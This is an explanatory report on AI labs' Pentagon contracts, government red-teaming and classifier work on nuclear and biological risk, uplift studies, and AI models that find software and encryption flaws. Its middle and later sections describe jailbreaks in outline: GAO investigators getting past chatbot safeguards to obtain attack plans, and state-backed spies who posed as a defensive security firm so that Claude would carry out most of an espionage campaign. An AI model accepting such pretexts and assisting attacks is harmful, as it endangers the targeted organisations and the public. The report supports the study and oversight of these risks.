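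A company can be closely involved in designing a system without knowing how it is later used. By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under its $200 million contract, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A separate partnership with Palantir had put Claude on classified systems before its rivals, and American forces were using it in the war against Iran. Biddle recounts that when a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of that war, Amodei did not know.

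### OpenAI's contract for classified networks

Only one of the released contracts, an OpenAI agreement dated February 27, 2026, covers work on classified networks. As of September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the other companies' equivalents. The OpenAI contract amends the company's prototype agreement of June 2025. It lets the military use OpenAI's services across its classified networks and provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. OpenAI may send them to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region of the world.

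The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out everything under the heading. The section might give OpenAI a real check on how the military uses its models, or it might only cover administrative details such as who attends meetings. Biddle found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI.

The Pentagon also blacked out a section on "OpenAI Mission Models", but an earlier version of the contract gives some idea of what the Pentagon wanted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the earlier version describes mission models as "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses, for example, to rank targets for a drone strike, so a model for officers who choose targets would need different safeguards.

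Whether OpenAI ever accepted this language is in dispute. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the version of the contract with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted that within hours, and said days later that it was not the final text. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

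In its denial, OpenAI still conceded the more important point, that the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because a model could answer questions about targets and still refuse to help a user build a nerve agent. But the Pentagon's request shows that a buyer can ask a lab to change the model as well as the policy.

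OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It later updated its public account of the deal with wording under which the department understands the surveillance limit to forbid deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The company also expected to join a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. The Intercept interprets the contract as still permitting whatever the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the limits forbid only what the law already forbids, but nobody can check that without the full text.

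### The deals of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would put products from seven more companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Oracle joined hours later, Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements permit "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security categories for systems that hold classified material.

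Of these companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train frontier models, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres that host other companies' models. Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Reflection had not publicly released a model.

Anthropic was not among the companies with new deals. Negotiations had collapsed after it insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, uses that Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included. The Pentagon presented the new deals as a way to avoid depending on any one supplier. Michael, its technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the leading company changes every month or so. By then the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified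 work off Anthropic's models.

Having several suppliers also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, because it can do without any one lab. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

Little is public about the terms. Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Hegseth for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. She worries about the word "lawful" because the law allows a great deal. The Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal information, and no statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) summarises a related concern from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches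 procurement law there. She thinks the Pentagon and technology companies are increasingly setting the rules for military AI through contracts, and that contracts may be badly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

More is known about Google's deal than about most of the others. It states that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such requirement in what OpenAI had published, and thought OpenAI's contract did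 seem to guarantee some limits on domestic surveillance. But less is known about OpenAI's contract than about Google's, and the unreleased part might undo that guarantee.

How much the military benefits from all this is less clear. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, in five months, but the number of users is a weak measure of benefit. One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or, for this user, build agents. Another official was more enthusiastic and refused to look at staff work that had not gone through AI at least once.

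### Personnel ties

People have also moved between the labs and the military. Paul Nakasone, who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In October 2025 Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year, $3.5 million contract for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, although the disclosure was visible only to people who logged in to the government's procurement site. The contract record shows that Cyber Command awarded it after a competition, and Nakasone had left the command by then. His board seat therefore does not prove favouritism, but it does give OpenAI a director who knows from the inside what such a customer wants.

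In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, to advise it part-time. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Seven years earlier, Google employees had objected to their company having any involvement in war. Meta and OpenAI had themselves banned military use of their models until recently. Like the Nakasone appointment, the commissions are better evidence of a change in executives' attitudes than of influence over particular contracts.

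### What employee protest achieved

In 2018 the protesters at Google got most of what they asked for. The company decided not to renew its Maven contract and adopted written limits on weapons and surveillance, which lasted nearly seven years, but it never promised to stay out of other military work.

Google employees achieved much less by protesting in 2026 than they had in 2018. Close to 600 signed an open letter when news of the classified-network deal leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the 2018 number. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called it "shameful" that Google could not veto uses and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military, and the company kept the contract.

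OpenAI's February deal caused dissent among employees and at least one senior resignation, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then kept the contract, with the added wording on surveillance. Customers may have influenced the change more than staff did, since a boycott costs money at once.

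Current and former Google employees gave Nolan several reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs have made people afraid for their jobs, and managers hope AI will replace some engineers. After Maven, Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees find it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because the company had never clearly told them about it.

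The work has changed too. An engineer on Maven in 2018 knew that the software was for drone footage. Someone who improves Gemini today improves it for students, programmers and the Pentagon at the same time, and can't withhold the improvement from any one of them. Google's management can also now argue, as it couldn't in 2018, that if it refused the Pentagon's terms, seven other companies would still supply the classified networks, and that the government's treatment of Anthropic showed refusing could hurt a company's business.

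The DeepMind researcher worried that Google had accepted permissive terms while language models were still limited, and would find it much harder to tighten those terms once the models became more capable. The researcher did not think that today's models would steer weapons, because they are too slow and too large to run on a drone.

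## Government testing of AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical risk

While the Pentagon was buying AI models, other agencies were testing whether the same models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. An AI company cannot do all of this testing by itself. To judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, an examiner has to know whether it is correct, and the information needed to check this is classified. An engineer without a security clearance can't tell a workable design from one that only sounds plausible. The engineer can't simply ask a government physicist either, because confirming that a design would work would reveal classified information.

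Much of the relevant knowledge in biology and chemistry is in journals and textbooks, so private groups can run experiments in biology and publish them without the government partner and secure room that nuclear tests need. In these fields, companies mainly lack expertise. A 2024 Homeland Security report warned that they had "inconsistent access" to specialists in chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, said that the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

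### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and here the testers tried to get weapons information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

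After a year of this, the two sides started to build a filter, which Anthropic announced on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. To build it, Anthropic needed a description of a dangerous conversation that did not itself contain anything secret. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate questions about developing a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification level low enough to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

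The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples the NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

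In the preliminary results, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Since missed harmful prompts were the only errors, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent could still have flagged none of them. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to make adjustments, which would inflate the results.

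The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because real misuse is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 nuclear conversations are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations and flag about 100 innocent ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be mistaken. (The numbers are invented, but any rare danger has this problem.)

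Anthropic saw false alarms when it switched the classifier on for part of Claude's traffic. People were discussing nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic has published no detection or false-alarm rate for real users, so the 96 per cent figure applies only to artificial prompts.

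Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on nuclear safety before she joined the AI Now Institute, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard. The NNSA's red-teaming results would do much to settle this, but Anthropic's account omits them. Even if Khlaaf is right about what Claude knows, the classifier could still be of some use in identifying people who are trying to get a weapon, though that wouldn't show that Claude would otherwise have helped them.

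The project also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company in March 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was about the Pentagon's use of Claude, not the classifier. By then Anthropic had offered its method to other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the approach could continue even if the partnership ended.

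### Uplift studies in biology

Uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps someone who wants to make a virus. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may not be much help with this. Researchers give the same tasks to people who have a model and to people who have only the internet, and compare how often each group succeeds. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent with it, the uplift is twofold. The comparison with the internet is essential because people can find a great deal with a search engine.

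Most early studies had only eight to ten participants and ended with a written plan. Two larger studies, both using models from 2025, came out in February 2026, and their results look very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which tests models, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding problems either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

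Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken, though the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the best answers the models could give and that practice would raise the uplift. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

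That study took place entirely on screen, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. There were 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were taught only safety and, before the random assignment, some general skills in using AI.

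The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Staff judged whether each sample passed without knowing which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. On the single tasks, the clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. This difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it among those who attended nearly every session. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers also split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of these, more people completed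 the step with models than without.

Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were bad at picking the right pieces of DNA, often producing wrong sequences that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the work is learned by watching someone else do it. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and people without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

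The trial was too small to rule out a real effect on the core tasks. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

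Amodei inferred from Anthropic's measurements that, as of mid-2025, AI was doubling or tripling the chance of success. The laboratory trial tested models from the same months, and its range of estimates includes a doubling but not a tripling, at least for the average task and the average novice. Small gains could still compound over a long project. If AI made each of three independent stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times, so their data do not show this compounding.

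Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, could explain why AI gave fourfold uplift in on-screen tests but little or none in the laboratory. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the RAND think tank, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to make an explosive. The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task that specialists had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Five of them completed the whole core sequence with search engines and videos. If hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than experts assumed, some of the risk predates the AI models.

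Together, the two studies support the view that a general-purpose model can help with skills a weapon-maker would need, but they do not show that it can enable a novice to make a weapon. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did the stages separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. Nobody worked with a dangerous organism or tried to turn one into a weapon. The average result for students is also weak evidence about the rare person with unusual talent and years to work on the problem. Trained scientists may gain more than novices because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, which matters if the worry is a state programme rather than a lone amateur.

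The models tested are also old by now. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and better models that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the researchers recorded. Public evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. Scale AI's DualChem grades a model's answers but doesn't measure what a person could do with them.

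### CAISI's tests before release

CAISI is supposed to give the government this kind of information before a model reaches the public. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later rewrote them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Its name and mission changed in 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for testing, and it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks on American infrastructure and chemical or biological weapons, according to Reuters. That wording favours harms that testers can measure over more speculative ones.

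The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models. The announcement gives no results and does not break the number down by model or risk.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can't measure how much a model contains about pathogens if it refuses every question on the subject, and anyone who gets around the refusals or steals the weights will have access to that knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given CAISI and its British counterpart access to their classifiers for separate tests of how well the safeguards withstand attack, CyberScoop reported.

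The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, where examiners can compare a model's answers with secret information. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS task force. The NSA's classified benchmark for cyber capability is a separate arrangement, set up by presidential order. CAISI cannot stop a release under these agreements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that officials were not blocking models, although early reviews might influence when and how companies released them. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company could presumably ignore a finding it disliked.

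### The GAO's test of public chatbots

CAISI's tests with safeguards removed do not show how well the finished products resist misuse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested this on the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing, deleting material or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

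GAO randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, a conventional bomb or an attack on the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Neither was a nuclear, biological or chemical attack. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and withheld which product had produced which plan.

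GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It is concerned that the models assembled the information into a plan within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. This implies that the models provided uplift, but the test did not measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without AI. GAO also tried each product only once, so the result shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often they do. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators may well have been more skilled than most people who would try this. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

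The test is weak evidence of whether the same products would help with a pathogen or a nuclear device, because companies have built extra filters for those and a plan is a much smaller part of the work. But the results do make safeguards a poor reason to ignore what a model can do without them. People have tried to use models for weapons outside tests. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, ABC News reported.

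## AI that finds security flaws: Claude Mythos and the encryption warnings

The evidence that AI models can break into computers is much stronger than the still thin evidence that they help people build weapons of mass destruction. A computer attack needs no laboratory or rare materials, and a model can work on it with the same tools it uses to write programs.

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records. To find one, a person studies the program, guesses where its developers went wrong and tests the guess on a running copy. Criminals and spies do this, and so do a company's own engineers and the outside testers it pays to attack its systems. They all do the same work until they find a flaw. A defender then reports it so the developer can write a patch, a corrected version of the program, while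 an attacker keeps it secret and uses it.

A lab can't train a model to find flaws only for defenders, because it can't see what a customer will do with the answer. It could make the model refuse to help with the later steps of a break-in, but honest security testers sometimes also take those steps to convince a sceptical client that a flaw is serious.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had got past its safeguards and used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The spies belonged to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, they told Claude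 they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

The spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some of their intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts. Its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the company's safeguards generally effective but acknowledges that attackers keep looking for ways around them. The spies had accounts, so they did not have to steal the model's weights or train a rival model. An American lead in AI therefore gives little protection against foreign spies who can use the leading product.

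Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and what it counts is unclear. If it counts separate steps, people could have done only a tenth of them and still made every important decision, such as which organisations to attack. The figure also measures how much labour the spies saved, not how well the attack worked.

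The general account is believable, though the percentage deserves less trust. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, and a story about Chinese spies supports that goal. But Anthropic also admitted that a foreign intelligence operation had run on its own product and that a simple lie had defeated its safeguards. A company inventing a threat for commercial reasons would probably have chosen one that made it look better.

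### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release. It gave access only to trusted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair security flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. Beating a range is harder than finding a single flaw because an attacker who has entered one computer still has to work through the network to reach anything valuable.

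Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, at least for a time, by holding the model back. The decision is therefore better evidence of what the company believed than any of Amodei's essays, although it also brought Anthropic much attention in Washington.

It is less certain how long the restriction delayed others from getting similar abilities. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had them already. They estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which would put Chinese developers at the level of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. They also estimated that model performance was doubling every four months. That figure depends heavily on how performance is measured, but if it is roughly right, any model under restriction will soon no longer be the most dangerous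 one.

Rosen and Covino supported limited access, provided that information about flaws reaches the people who can repair them soon enough. They proposed that the Director of National Intelligence's office become a central point for sharing that information, and that the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, use AI to test federal systems for weaknesses. The Energy Department's laboratories would do similar work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

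Rosen and Covino also noticed a gap in the government's testing. CAISI's agreements with the labs appeared to cover only models that a company intended to release. If a lab decides a model is too dangerous to release, the model may therefore fall outside the government's main civilian testing arrangement, even while the lab's own staff keep using it. Rosen and Covino wanted new agreements for internal models and at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

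When Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs about Mythos in April, the White House had not yet settled on a policy. Even banks that spend heavily on security have good reason to worry about a model like this, because they share suppliers and payment networks with other banks. A flaw in one widely used product could expose many of them at once, and only the supplier can write the patch. The episode contributed to the presidential order of June 2, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5 became one of the first AI models to come under export controls.

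### The British test of OpenAI's Astra models

Within eight months, two models beat a much harder cyber range than the one Mythos Preview had taken over. The UK AI Security Institute published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that has hardened its systems. Designers of cyber ranges often plant a way in, but Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately leave one, so the models had to find their own.

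Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

The institute acknowledged that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network during the attack, and that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. All of these made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The test shows that the models can defeat hardened software, but not whether they can get past security staff who notice an intruder and respond.

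The low cost makes these limits less reassuring. If a model with the same running costs succeeded only once in 50 attempts against networks with active defenders (a hypothetical rate), each success would still cost about $8,400, which is cheap for a spy agency or a criminal gang. The attacker would have to keep the 49 failures from attracting attention, but could spread them over 49 companies.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale, and the institute concluded that its test result supported the rating. This was useful because a lab might understate the danger to release a model sooner or exaggerate it to impress investors and governments, and a foreign government's testers have less reason to do either. But the test did not measure how well the safeguards on the released products work.

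### Do such tools favour defence?

A developer can search its own program for flaws before anyone else sees it. Once the developer finds a flaw and users install the patch, attackers can no longer exploit it, even if they had found it earlier and were saving it. If AI makes searching easy, developers could in principle find nearly everything that an attacker with the same model would find. Limiting the model's release also gives developers a head start. OpenAI and Anthropic made this argument in December 2026, writing that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

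The weak point in the argument is that discovery is only the first part of a defender's work. Someone has to write the patch, test that it does not break anything, and install it on every machine, including old hospital equipment and power station controllers that operators are reluctant to switch off. An attacker can use the same discovery at once and needs only one unpatched flaw. Rosen and Covino expected attackers to gain from faster discovery, and defenders to adapt more slowly unless the government gave them sustained help.

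The outcome therefore depends on whether defenders can finish their repairs before attackers get comparable tools. With a head start of seven months, a cloud company that updates its software every week can fix many flaws, but a small water company with no security staff may not fix any. AI that finds flaws probably helps well-funded defenders and, for at least some years, leaves many others more exposed. This could change if governments or large suppliers made the repairs for organizations that can't make them themselves.

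Defenders also lose their head start if someone steals the model. Anthropic could find the spies of 2025 and close their accounts, but it could not have cut off a stolen copy. According to Rosen and Covino, most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to capable states and criminal groups. The argument for limited release assumes that the limits hold, so other organisations' defence depends partly on the labs' security.

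### AI and the mathematics of encryption

The public learned of a different kind of flaw in late 2026. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a large enough product. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, depends on that difficulty. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of today's web traffic, depends on another problem of this kind.

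A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though no such machine exists yet. NIST has therefore been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, based on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

If someone finds a shortcut to one of these problems, every product that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once. No patch can correct the mathematics, so everyone has to switch to a different system. Governments had expected the switch to take a long time. In March 2026 Google set itself a target of 2029, and in June President Trump signed an order on encryption that moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

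Two separate discoveries then became public within three days, and many people confused them.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers saw no practical danger in the method. It would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. But governments want everyone to adopt these standards, and Anthropic was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long term, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. NIST said afterwards that it remained confident in its standards.

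The second discovery was more serious because it concerned encryption already in use. Its details are still secret. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. But in a notice to the owners of classified systems on the same day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" and called for the upgrade to be accelerated immediately. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

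The two official descriptions are compatible because a threat can be both distant and urgent. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Suppose a foreign ministry needs its cables to stay secret for 20 years and takes four years to replace its encryption. If an enemy learns to break the old system ten years from now, everything the ministry sends before the replacement is finished will be exposed while it is still sensitive. Some equipment also has encryption built into the hardware, so a machine bought today with the old system may keep it for life. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

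### What the companies confirmed and what outsiders guessed

The announcements caused considerable alarm, partly because they followed rumours that AI was about to settle P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the administration and the two labs then coordinated their statements to calm people.

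In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice research, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

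The companies also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. Researchers who find a weakness in widely used cryptography normally gain great prestige by publishing it. The labs gave up that prestige by keeping the work secret, which they did in consultation with the security agencies.

Nobody with official knowledge has identified the affected systems or explained how weak they are. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, collected the theories in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack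 on common elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

None of this is confirmed, and "broken" can mislead people who are not cryptographers. Specialists call a system broken when any method beats its intended security, even if the method is impractical to carry out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and that the upgrade was a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, likewise found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

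Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could also put important systems out of action, and compares it with the year 2000 computer repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weakness, will be among the first to be protected from it. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, about three years before the federal deadline. Few hospitals or local governments could move that quickly.

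### The reported request to pause

A weakness in widely used encryption endangers the American secrets that the NSA protects, but it could also help the agency read foreign ones. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds itself, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. Private companies discovered them this time, so the agency could not keep them secret without the companies' cooperation.

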